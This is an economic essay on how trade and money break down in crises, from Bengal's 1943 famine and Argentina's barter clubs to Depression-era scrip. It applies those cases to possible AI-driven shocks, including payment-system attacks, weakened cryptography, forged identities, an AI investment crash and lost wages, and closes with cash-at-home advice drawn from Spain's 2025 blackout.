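Goods that appear in shops overnight must have been made earlier. The reform led owners to sell their stocks, and these sales helped everyone with money to spend but involved no new production.

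Historians disagree about how much the reform contributed to the rise in the index. Werner Abelshauser argued in the 1970s that recovery was already under way in 1947, as repairs to the railways let coal and materials move again. He also thought that firms had hidden part of their output before the reform, so the official index exaggerated the later increase. Albrecht Ritschl re-examined the evidence in the 1980s and defended the view that the reform substantially boosted production. Any estimate of the boost depends heavily on how much output firms had been hiding, which is hard to measure.

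*The Marshall Plan* finds that American aid, which also gets much of the credit in popular accounts, was too small to have sped up recovery much by paying for investment or repairs. The paper argues that the aid did prepare the way for growth, partly through the conditions attached to the money. Tooze (2011) points out that neither the aid nor the new currency completed Germany's reconstruction.

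Deregulation was also somewhat less sudden than it is often made out to be. The Fraser Institute repeats an anecdote in which Erhard says he has abolished rationing, but its own table lists a food ration of 1,990 calories for July 1948. Controls on rents and some basic goods lasted longer still. Because the new currency, freer prices and lower taxes arrived so close together, nobody can say with much confidence what each would have done alone.

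The reform's effect on exchange is clearer than its effect on production. Millions of people stopped going to the countryside for food in the same week, which repaired railways can't explain. The reform probably raised production too, since workers had more time and a reason to earn money, but some of the recorded increase would have happened without it.

### When freeing prices is enough

Poland had a similar experience when it freed prices in January 1990. In October 1989, 62% of its firms said shortages of supplies or labour were limiting production, but by April 1990 only 10% did. Russia freed most of its prices in 1992 and still had widespread shortages three years later. Hirshleifer's explanation, that economies recover when governments restore property and markets, fits Germany and Poland better than Russia.

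One likely reason is that some firms could replace a supplier more easily than others. If a German manufacturer's supplier held back steel because Reichsmarks were worthless, sound money solved the problem. A factory in Kyrgyzstan might have had only one possible source for a part, and price reform could not quickly create another. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that Soviet republics were more specialised than Poland or the Czech Republic, and further from western firms that could have stepped in, though they call this speculation.

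They also use their theory to explain why China's output grew while it introduced markets. China's industry was simpler and spread over many small factories, and the state went on requiring deliveries to its own firms. The state also promised to keep those firms open, so suppliers had reason to protect their relationships with them.

This gives governments some reason to support old firms temporarily when their suppliers might otherwise leave for better offers. Blanchard and Kremer still advise against it in most cases, because subsidies require taxes, weaken the pressure to change and are politically hard to end. Support can keep a supply network together while its members still expect to trade, but by 1997 Blanchard and Kremer thought it was probably too late to restore most of the old Soviet networks.

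## When goods are available but people have nothing to sell

Farms and factories can produce normally while some people go hungry, because most people have to sell something before they can buy food. In Radford's prison camp everyone received the same rations, so a man with nothing to sell could still eat. A landless farm labourer has only his work to sell, so how well he eats depends on how much food a day's work will buy.

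In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) uses "exchange entitlement" to mean everything a person could get by trading their property or labor at current prices. If no trade would get them enough food, they will starve unless someone gives them some.

### A wage that buys a quarter as much rice

Suppose a labourer works 25 days a month for 40 cents a day, and rice costs 10 cents a kilo. The most rice he can get is

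F = q × w / p = 25 × 40 / 10 = 100 kilos a month,

where q is the number of days he works, w is his daily wage and p is the price of rice. His family needs 60 kilos, so he has something left for other things. If the price of rice rises to 40 cents and his wage stays the same, he can buy only 25 kilos. He works as hard as before and has lost no property. If his employer also cuts him to 15 days a month, he can buy 15 kilos.

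A share-cropper farms someone else's land for part of the harvest. If his share is 70 kilos a month, he was poorer than the labourer before the price rise, but he can still feed his family after it unless his crop fails. A village barber may be worse off than either, because a haircut now buys less rice and his customers, who are also short of food, cut their own hair.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal, then a province of British India, had about 60 million people. Japan's occupation of Burma in 1942 cut off imports of Burmese rice, and that autumn a cyclone, floods and a fungus damaged Bengal's main rice crop. The price of a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to over 30 by late May 1943 and 37 in August. An official inquiry put the famine's death toll at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculates that the inquiry's own method gives around 3 million.

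Sen found wages for unskilled farm workers near the town of Bolpur in the logbooks of a local farm and dairy. A seer is a unit of weight equal to about two pounds.

| | Dec 1941 | Nov 1942 | May 1943 | Jan 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily wage (rupees) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Seers of rice a day's wage would buy | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

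By May 1943 the wage had risen by about a third, but rice cost more than five times as much. A day's work that had once bought over five pounds of rice now bought little more than one. Across the whole province, according to rougher figures, grain prices nearly quadrupled between 1939–40 and 1943, while farm wages rose by about 30%. Rice prices had been fairly stable for decades, so employers and workers were not used to adjusting wages to them. Labourers also earned much of their income at the December harvest, and the price of rice then tripled before the next busy season.

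The people who had to buy their rice suffered most. According to a survey of 386 villages that Sen uses, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of the families of peasants and share-croppers. The government had removed larger boats from much of the province in case the Japanese invaded, so many fishermen had lost their livelihood and also faced higher prices.

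Because Calcutta's war industries mattered to the government, it worked with employers to guarantee food to more than a million workers and their dependants there. Starving villagers walked to the city, and some died outside well-stocked shops. This could happen without anyone breaking the law, because the villagers had no legal claim to the food and the police were protecting the shopkeepers' property.

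Sen argues that Bengal had enough rice to avoid a famine. He estimates that the supply of rice and wheat per person was about 9% higher in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. The rice supply was only about 5% below its average for the previous five years. He attributes the rise in prices largely to wartime spending, which the government financed partly by printing money, and to farmers and traders who held rice back because they expected its price to rise. Indian provinces had also banned grain exports to one another, so cheaper rice from elsewhere could not bring Bengal's prices down.

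### Was there really enough food?

Peter Bowbrick, the most persistent critic of this account, objects in *Professor Sen's version* that the supply figures rest on crop forecasts instead of estimates made after the harvest. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, he also doubts that well-paid war workers could have raised demand enough to cause the famine. Arithmetic supports him on this. If five million people in war workers' families had each eaten a quarter more than usual, the extra would have been only about 2% of the province's food.

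Sen's account therefore depends heavily on hoarding, but Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, finds little sign of it. In June 1943 the government sent tens of thousands of helpers to look for hidden rice in the countryside. They found about 300,000 tons, but the Bengal government said people needed almost all of it. In August, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found roughly a month's supply for the city. These results are fairly convincing because officials had publicly blamed hoarders and so had a strong reason to find them. Prices also fell less after the next harvest than they would have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks.

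Ó Gráda concludes that food really was short, though nobody can say exactly how short. One leading rice merchant put the shortage at a million tons, about a ninth of a normal year's rice crop. Imports could have covered it in peacetime, but the other provinces sent little, and the war cabinet in London refused to provide enough ships.

*The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* concludes that later research has largely supported Sen. Jungkow and Anderson (2024), in *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943*, argue that earlier writers neglected the food searches, the removal of boats and the barriers between provinces. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper*, rejects a suggestion that he and Sen disagree mainly about words. He is right, because money alone would do much less good in a true shortage. If labourers get cash but no more rice arrives, they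 can outbid some other buyers, but the price rises and somebody else goes without. Sen himself thought relief required a large public stock of food, whatever had caused the famine.

However, a shortage alone can't explain who starved. Suppose 100 households each eat 10 sacks of rice a year, and the supply falls by 10%, from 1,000 sacks to 900. If 75 households grow their own rice or have a guaranteed supply, and still eat 750 sacks, the other 25 must share 150 sacks instead of 250, a 40% cut.

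Where people died also supports Sen up to a point. Harvest losses were worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. Ó Gráda finds that the fall in a district's farm output does little to explain its death rate. The eastern districts normally bought rice from elsewhere, and at the height of the famine rice cost about twice as much in parts of the east as in Calcutta.

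Bengal is therefore a doubtful example of the broader claim in Sen (1981), *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, that famines often happen without a significant fall in food per person. But it still shows how quickly a family living on a fixed wage can become unable to afford enough food.

### Argentina's barter clubs

Bengal's labourers needed someone to pay them more for their work. In Argentina, many people who had lost their wages tried to become one another's customers. A group of environmentalists and professionals started the first barter club near Buenos Aires in 1995, with about 30 members, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002). Members called themselves "prosumers" because everyone was supposed to both produce and consume.

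At first the members used mutual credit, in which a shared ledger adds the price of each sale to the seller's balance and subtracts it from the buyer's. As the clubs grew, they printed notes called *créditos* instead.

Recession and unemployment brought in new members from 1998, and the clubs grew much faster when the economy collapsed at the end of 2001. One of the founders, Horacio Covas, soon went from setting up ten clubs a week to forty, according to a press report, *Cash-strapped Argentines return to bartering system*. A summary of Gómez (2009), *Argentina’s Parallel Currency*, gives a peak of 2.5 million participants and 4,700 marketplaces. Fernández Mayo, in *El trueque solidario*, puts the number of participants at over seven million in 2002, which would have been nearly a fifth of the population.

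Nearly all the participants in the press report were out of work. One former cook sold empanadas. Others were self-employed but had run out of customers. Unlike the cook, hundreds of thousands of public employees outside Buenos Aires still had jobs, but they had gone unpaid for months because the government had no cash for salaries.

The cook could sell her food for credits, but the club's unemployed members produced little of the flour, filling and cooking gas she needed to make it. Suppose the ingredients for a batch cost her 5 pesos and she sold it for 12 credits. However many credits she earned, she could not bake again without another 5 pesos. Trade in the clubs therefore depended on pesos from outside, which the members lacked.

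The clubs also had trouble limiting how much money they issued. Saiag (2013) describes the first national network, from 1995 to 2000, as a federation in which many groups issued notes in the same unit. This arrangement gives each group a reason to print too much. If ten clubs each have 10,000 credits in circulation and one prints another 10,000 for its members, those members can spend twice as much as before, while prices rise by perhaps 10% in all ten clubs. Two networks with centralised issue later challenged this model, but they were also in crisis by 2002, so putting one body in charge of printing was not enough to prevent a crisis.

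Valente attributes the clubs' decline to inflation, speculation, scarcities, forged credits and a plunge in membership. These problems would have made each other worse. A member who had paid pesos for flour lost the most by accepting credits that were falling in value, so she had good reason to stop bringing flour to the clubs. The credits then bought less of what people needed, as happened with the Bully Mark in Radford's camp when its shop filled with prunes and chocolate. The government also began paying unemployed heads of household a cash benefit in 2002, and the peso economy started to recover the next year. Most of the networks disappeared, though Gómez (2012), in *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems*, reports that some survived.

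The clubs did help people while they lasted. *Argentina's Barter Network* (Pearson, 2003) describes them as a lifeline for the long-term unemployed and the "new poor", even before the worst of the crisis. Gomez (2016) argues more generally that having several currencies kept the Argentine economy working, because people used them for different purposes and in different places. Her argument is most convincing for places that had run out of pesos but still had goods to trade. *Time* reported that the town of Gonzales Chaves accepted eggs and chickens as tax payments and used them to feed poor families.

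### Potatoes and scrip in Salt Lake City

Americans had tried much the same thing in the Great Depression. In the summer of 1931 Benjamin Stringham brought several truckloads of potatoes to Salt Lake City, Utah, and began swapping them. One of his first trades was with a barber who had no customers for three-quarters of his working time. Farmers, mechanics and painters joined in, and in January 1932 the group became the Natural Development Association. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1933) studied it and similar groups.

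The association paid its workers in scrip, a substitute for money that only certain people accept. Someone who sanded a floor for two days might receive $10 in coupons. He could spend them at the association's store or with a dentist on its list, and the dentist could then spend them at the store. The association destroyed each coupon when it came back, which gave it much better control over the amount in circulation than the Argentine clubs had.

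Members could buy a wide range of goods and services with their scrip. The store sold 180 tons of onions and 110 tons of carrots in two months. Eight doctors, three dentists and some landlords accepted scrip. A struggling music company sold the association 50 pianos, and members bought all of them within a month. The company paid part of its employees' wages with the scrip, which let it avoid some layoffs.

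The association had hoped to do without dollars altogether, but it needed them for electricity, telephones, petrol and some basic goods. It paid farmers cash for meat, so members had to pay half the price of meat in cash. A haircut cost 25 cents in scrip and 10 cents in cash. Members also needed cash to pay bus or tram fares and landlords who refused scrip.

It tried to make more of these goods itself, mostly without success. It financed an oil refinery that could not get crude oil, and bought part of a coal mine that had low-grade coal and poor equipment. Its tannery lacked the right machinery and chemicals. Members made a few pairs of shoes by hand from the leather, but these cost considerably more than shoes in ordinary shops, and their only advantage was that people with no cash could buy them.

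Sales rose from $57 in January 1932 to $72,000 in October, then fell to about $16,000 in January 1933. The bureau attributes the fall to the end of the harvest and to losses from bad management and failed businesses. Heavy snow also kept farmers from bringing in vegetables. Too much scrip does not seem to have caused the fall, so controlling the currency well could not protect the association from a shortage of things to buy.

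The association could not give everyone work either. It supplied 50,306 days of work in the first eleven months of 1932, which would average about 25 days for each of the roughly 2,000 members it had by early 1933. It also limited how many people it admitted from each occupation. It had 23 carpenters, with another 59 on file as applicants, but only 11 labourers, with another 141 on file. Members sometimes bid against each other for jobs, and employers used this to pay less.

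Towns, businesses and other self-help groups across the country also issued scrip. SPMC's *Scrip Issued during the Great Depression of the 1930s* notes that the United States had no comprehensive safety net for the unemployed when the decade began. Some local governments hired jobless people and paid them in scrip, which they could exchange for food and other necessities at public stores. Elvins's *Selling Scrip to America* reports that these schemes peaked in the early 1930s and faded as President Roosevelt's New Deal programmes began. Federal jobs and relief gave people dollars, which they could spend anywhere.

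### Lacking money and lacking something to sell

Stringham's barber and the farmers who joined him each had something the other wanted. They lacked only a way to pay, and scrip provided one. Americans with jobs and savings were in the same position when Roosevelt closed the banks for about a week in March 1933. Many towns and employers issued scrip, which people no longer needed once the banks reopened.

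The 141 labourers had a different problem, which was that nobody wanted their work. If the association had printed $50 in scrip for each of them, they could have bought onions, but the farmers would then have held $7,050 in claims on that unwanted work. The farmers would in effect have been giving the onions away, and they would probably have stopped accepting the scrip once they noticed.

New money can sometimes create work. In a recession, shops and factories stand idle because they have too few customers, and extra spending may lead them to hire again. Many towns issued scrip hoping for this. But it works only if employers still need workers when sales recover, and a firm that has automated a job can meet new orders without hiring anyone to do it.

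A translator who charges $20 a page can buy a week's food for $100 by translating five pages. If software does the same work for 10 cents a page and she has to match its price, she needs to translate 1,000 pages to buy the same food. Paying her in scrip would not help, because a page would still be worth only 10 cents. Her position is like the Bengal labourer's, except that her rate has fallen instead of food prices rising. She could escape it if she found other work that sold, or if automation also made food and everything else she needed far cheaper.

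She might also trade with other people who had lost their jobs. They could agree to buy from each other at the old prices, as Utah's members could buy expensive hand-made shoes with scrip when they had no cash for cheap ones. In principle, displaced workers could live much as they had before. But the members in Utah still needed leather, chemicals and fuel, and had to compete with everyone else for them. Displaced workers trading among themselves would also need their own land, energy and materials, or something to sell to the rest of the economy to pay for them.

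Sen thought that social security, more than average wealth, prevented famine in rich countries. Without it, he wrote, unemployment in Britain and America would have led to widespread starvation. A benefit is part of a person's exchange entitlement, and they can receive it even when no one will hire them. But if the government fixes the benefit in money, rising prices can make it inadequate, just as they can a wage. A payment that buys 100 kilos of rice will buy only 25 if the price quadruples.

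## Which AI-driven shocks would resemble these collapses

A translator who loses work to AI could go hungry even while every bank and court still functioned. AI could also damage those institutions through attacks on payment systems, weakened cryptography, forged records or a financial crash. Each of these would disrupt a different part of trade, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

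### Attacks on payment systems

An attack that shut down a country's payment network would stop clearing and settlement, much as the Irish bank disputes did, but without the weeks of warning that let people stock up on notes and cheque books. Sudan's app outages are probably a closer precedent.

An attack that altered the accounts would be worse. Irish publicans could hold cheques for months because the banks' records would eventually show who had money. If an attack left a bank unsure whether a customer had £20 or £2,000, the bank could restore a copy of its records from before the attack, but it would then have to reconstruct every payment made since. Customers would have an incentive to report the money they had received but not the money they had spent.

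The public evidence is mostly about weaknesses that attackers could use. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It says "tech on the cheap" has left old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The higher count alone doesn't show whether defenders are worse off, because they can fix flaws they find before attackers do. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies around 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, against fewer than 700 in 2025. Defenders therefore have about twice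 as many urgent repairs to make.

Having several payment systems helps less if they share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated when institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Suppose a country has three payment apps, and each fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 2,700 years. If all three also depend on a cloud provider that fails one day in 200, they fail together about twice a year.

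### Weakened cryptography

Banks use cryptography to keep passwords secret and to check who sent a payment order. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls and electricity grids among the things cryptography protects. The sender signs a payment order with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could sign orders in the sender's name.

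On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography, which governments want to adopt before quantum computers can break today's methods. A panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack matters because the work it requires grows slowly as lattices get larger. Let n be the size of a lattice's structured parts. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, raising n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work by 2¹⁰²⁴. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the kind of growth the panel describes, the same change multiplies the work by about two million, from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ steps.

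These formulas leave out other factors, which are currently enormous. Breaking even the smallest versions of the new US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and the attack also needs a large quantum computer. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the switch, preferably with hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

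On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other agencies issued a separate warning about methods already in use. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but said these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". In guidance reported by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

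Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The agencies have not confirmed this. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's paper. He told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it and that people should not worry about their bank accounts, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

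Valsorda and Whitehouse could both be right. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer, which is more than anyone can run. If a new attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, a machine doing a trillion steps a second would need about 38,000 years to find one key, but a million such machines would need about 14 days. That might be worth the money to a government that wanted to impersonate a central bank, but it would not be worth it to a thief who wanted to empty a current account.

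Bitcoin is especially exposed because its holders prove ownership with signatures on a 256-bit curve, and no bank or court can reverse a theft. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported bitcoin at a two-year low the day after the NSA's warning, though the warning may not have caused the fall.

Replacements for weak cryptography already exist, whereas Somalia had no replacement for its central bank. About 70% of UK internet traffic has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. Older systems will take longer. A US executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest of the government's migration.

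Attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later, so switching to new cryptography will not protect old secrets. It will stop forged payments once banks refuse the old signatures. Electronic contracts and property deeds are harder to protect, because a forger with an old key could backdate a document unless somebody kept an independent record of when the real one existed.

### Forged identities and records

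Fraudsters can use AI to impersonate someone without breaking any cryptography. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. The payment system correctly sent the money where he directed it.

Cheap forgery would mainly damage private enforcement, because a cheat could easily start again under a new name. If AI can invent a new identity for him, complete with references and years of business letters, strangers can safely trust him with only about as much as that identity costs to make. Forged complaints would also do harm, because a list of defaulters like the one in Milgrom and colleagues' model would be useless if cheats could fill it with the names of honest traders.

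People who meet in person would lose much less, so trade would probably shrink towards neighbours and old customers, as credit did in Ireland. So far, the evidence is limited to individual frauds, and there is little sign that sellers in general have stopped trusting strangers.

### A crash after the AI investment boom

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion in bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

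Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns $10 billion in shares. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses the value of the shares and a large customer, so it may struggle to repay its own lenders.

Whether a crash would disrupt payments depends on whether banks bear the losses. Investors who own shares outright become poorer when prices fall, but their banks stay open. A bank with $100 of loans, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money, is insolvent once it loses more than $8. People would then have little reason to accept cheques drawn on that bank, so Ireland's experience would be a poor guide.

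Governments know how to respond to this kind of shock. They can guarantee deposits, and central banks can lend to banks that are short of cash. A crash could cause a deep recession, but the currency's issuer, the courts and the police would remain in place, as they did in America in 1933 but not in Somalia in 1991.

A financial crash could coincide with mass job losses, because AI can be very useful and still earn too little for the companies that built it to repay their investors. If competition drives the price of AI services close to their running costs, customers can replace workers cheaply while the developers cannot repay what they borrowed for data centres, which could put banks in trouble too.

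### Lost wages and the taxes on them

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 110 while the workers' share falls from 52% to 49.6%, their pay rises from 52 to about 54.6. The falling share also doesn't distinguish AI from other causes of higher profits. It shows that pay is growing more slowly than the economy, whereas the Bengal labourers' wages bought less food than before.

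Data on particular jobs offer a more direct sign. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a tracker of 4.6 million workers in the United States, which shows employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year. At 4% a year, nearly a fifth of those jobs would disappear in five years. But researchers disagree about which occupations are exposed. The economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of exposure, some based on what workers actually use AI for and others on what AI could do in theory. The measures differed most for jobs that people often consider at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

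Governments would also lose revenue, because many tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 in wages taxed at 30% and 40 in profits taxed at 15%.

| | Wages | Profits taxed at home | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| After automation, extra profits stay at home | 36 | 84 | 23.4 |
| After automation, extra profits go abroad | 36 | 40 | 16.8 |

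In the second row, the economy has grown by a fifth, but tax revenue has fallen slightly just as more people need benefits. The government could fix this by taxing profits more. A country whose employers buy their AI from foreign companies has a much harder problem, since it can't easily tax those companies' profits.

### Would states still invest in their citizens?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, fear that governments able to raise this money might not spend it on the public. They compare AI to oil. States funded by oil often neglect their people because they don't need a productive population to tax. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would gain little from paying for schools, wages or benefits.

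Olson's theory of the stationary bandit leads to the same conclusion. A ruler who takes half of all output will build a school that costs 1 and adds 4 to output, but not if machines do most of the work and the school adds only 1.

But real oil states vary a lot. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences mainly by what rulers thought they had to do to stay in power.

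So rulers may look after people whose work they don't need, if those people can vote them out or otherwise threaten them. Drago and Laine accept this, and count Norway among the states that live on oil. But they also expect AI to replace soldiers and officials, whose cooperation rulers now need. That prediction is more speculative than the fall in wages, and much of their argument depends on it. They don't consider the outcome inevitable, and propose spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

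Drago and Laine imagine a strong government that has little reason to help its people. Equatorial Guinea is a better precedent for this danger than Somalia, where the state collapsed and could no longer protect people or collect taxes.

### Living on savings

People who expect to lose their wages could try to live on investments instead. Drago and Laine think capital will buy more than ever once it can pay for machine labour, which would give those who already own it a lasting advantage. At a return of 4% a year, replacing a $40,000 wage takes $1 million. If AI raised the return to 10%, the sum needed would fall to $400,000, which is still far more than most people have.

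An investment, too, is only a claim on somebody else. A shareholder needs a register that lists him as an owner, company accounts he can trust, and a court that will stop managers from keeping his dividends. If forged news and statements made it impossible to tell what a company was worth, he could lose his stake without knowing whom to sue.

Savers have lost access to sound investments before. A British bondholder who faced a tax summons in 1970 owned a sound bond, but the register was locked in an Irish vault. In 1918 Russia's factory owners lost their factories to the state, although many were still standing. Germany's currency reform of 1948 wiped out most bank savings, but shopkeepers kept their stock.

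Savings therefore help people who lose their jobs, but protect them little if institutions fail. Anyone who expects both would need to rely partly on things they can use or trade directly, which are harder to store and easier to steal.

### How much time would there be?

A major disagreement is over how fast the change will come. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The economist Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

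Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. For instance, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

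Their argument is most reassuring about wages. If a hospital takes ten years to reorganise around AI, its staff have time to retrain or retire, and the government has time to change taxes.

It is less reassuring about security, where slow organisations make the shock more dangerous. One attacker can use a new discovery immediately, while thousands of banks and suppliers have to replace their systems to stop him. In the cryptography case, AI companies disclosed discoveries in 2026, and the US government's migration may last until 2035.

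Delays in adopting AI could also make a crash more likely. A company that borrows for a data centre has to pay interest on schedule, even if its customers take longer than expected to find profitable uses for AI. So Kapoor and his co-authors could be right about the pace of change while the Bank of England is right to worry about the debt.

### Help from outside

Most people in the historical cases drew on something that still worked elsewhere. The prisoners in Radford's camp had a good market, but it broke down when the Red Cross parcels stopped. An AI shock that reached many countries at once could remove this kind of outside support.

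| Past case | Support from outside | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1970 | Sterling and banks that stayed open | An attack or crash that hit British and Irish banks together |
| Somalia after 1991 | Money from relatives working abroad | Job losses in the countries where they work |
| Zimbabwe, 2009 | US dollars | Failure of dollar payment systems, although paper dollars would survive |
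| Salt Lake City, 1932 | Farmers who wanted members' work | Machines that did the same work for less |

Remittances may be the most vulnerable. They helped Somali families because a nurse in London could keep her job during a war in Mogadishu. If AI cut wages in both cities, the nurse and her family could need help at the same time. Cryptography is also a shared weakness, because banks around the world use the same few methods.

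But the outside can be anything that the shock leaves working, not just another country. Bagmen kept many people in Russian cities alive with grain from the Russian countryside, since peasants could still farm without the factories. If a cyberattack stopped every bank transfer in the world for a month, farms, paper money and local credit might still work, at least until farmers ran out of fuel or spare parts. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that people live in different places and circumstances, so some could adapt even after a global disaster.

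Modern economies may have less of this independence than Russia did in 1918. A supermarket company that can't order electronically may not know what to send to which shop, and its long supply chain can fail at more points. A global shock would be most dangerous if it stopped payments and deliveries together, because cash and trust between neighbours can't replace missing food.

### More output instead of less

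AI also differs from these collapses because it may raise output. By 1920, Russia's national income per person had fallen to 41% of its prewar level, so no way of sharing it could have restored everyone's standard of living.

Suppose 100 people each earn 1, and AI then raises total output from 100 to 150 but leaves 40 of them with no income. Paying those 40 people their old incomes would take 40, or about 27% of output. The other 60 would still have 110, or about 1.83 each. If output had instead fallen to 50, sharing it equally would have left everyone with half their old income.

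The extra output has to include things that poor people buy. Cheaper software and legal advice would not feed anyone directly, and data centres compete with households for electricity. If food and housing became more expensive, a transfer equal to somebody's old wage would no longer be enough.

The 40 people also need a government that is willing and able to tax the gains, and a working payment system to deliver the money. A country could lose any of these even while its output rises. A long payment outage would be a nuisance for households with wages and savings, but it could leave people who live on a weekly transfer without food within days.

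## Measures that would keep exchange going through an AI disruption

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity at 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, and some places had none for about 22 hours. An AI-assisted attack on power or phone networks could affect shoppers in much the same way, though AI played no part in this blackout. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares that day with Monday 7 April, when trade was normal.

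From noon to midnight, card payments in Spain came to €340 million instead of €757 million, a fall of 55%. Payments through Bizum, a service for sending money by phone, fell by over 75%, and cash machine withdrawals by 34%. At the worst moments, small shops took over 80% fewer card payments than usual. Large shops did much better, taking almost as many as usual in the early afternoon. They were more likely to have generators, and some could approve cards without a network connection. Flat batteries in card terminals don't seem to have mattered much, since a charge lasts about 24 hours in ordinary use. Many small shops closed because they couldn't run their computers or scales.

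The systems that settle payments between banks kept working during the blackout in Spain, with occasional delays. Spain's own systems had backup arrangements, and the euro area's shared systems are in Italy and Germany, which the blackout did not affect. But even if a central bank keeps its systems running, people can't buy bread when the shop, their phones and the cash machines have all stopped working.

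### Cash at home

Cash is the simplest way to pay when a payment network fails, but people need to have it beforehand. Fewer than 4% of Spain's cash machines had an alternative power source, and even those needed a network connection. In the European Central Bank article *Keep calm and carry cash*, Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) cite a survey in which 39% of Spaniards said they kept a cash reserve at home. Many people evidently wished they had kept more, as withdrawals were more than double their normal level on each of the two days after the blackout. In the Balearic and Canary Islands, which never lost power, withdrawals jumped during the blackout itself.

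Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping about €70 to €100 per person in cash, or enough for roughly 72 hours. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, recommends about SEK 1,000 per adult, a little under €100, in *Payments Report 2026* (2026), based on a week's spending on food. At an interest rate of 2%, a person holding that much loses SEK 20 a year in interest and risks theft. The Riksbank accepts that many households can't spare a large amount and says a smaller one still helps.

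It also recommends mixed denominations. A household with two 500-krona notes may be unable to buy bread for 40 kronor if the shop has no change, as often happened in Zimbabwe.

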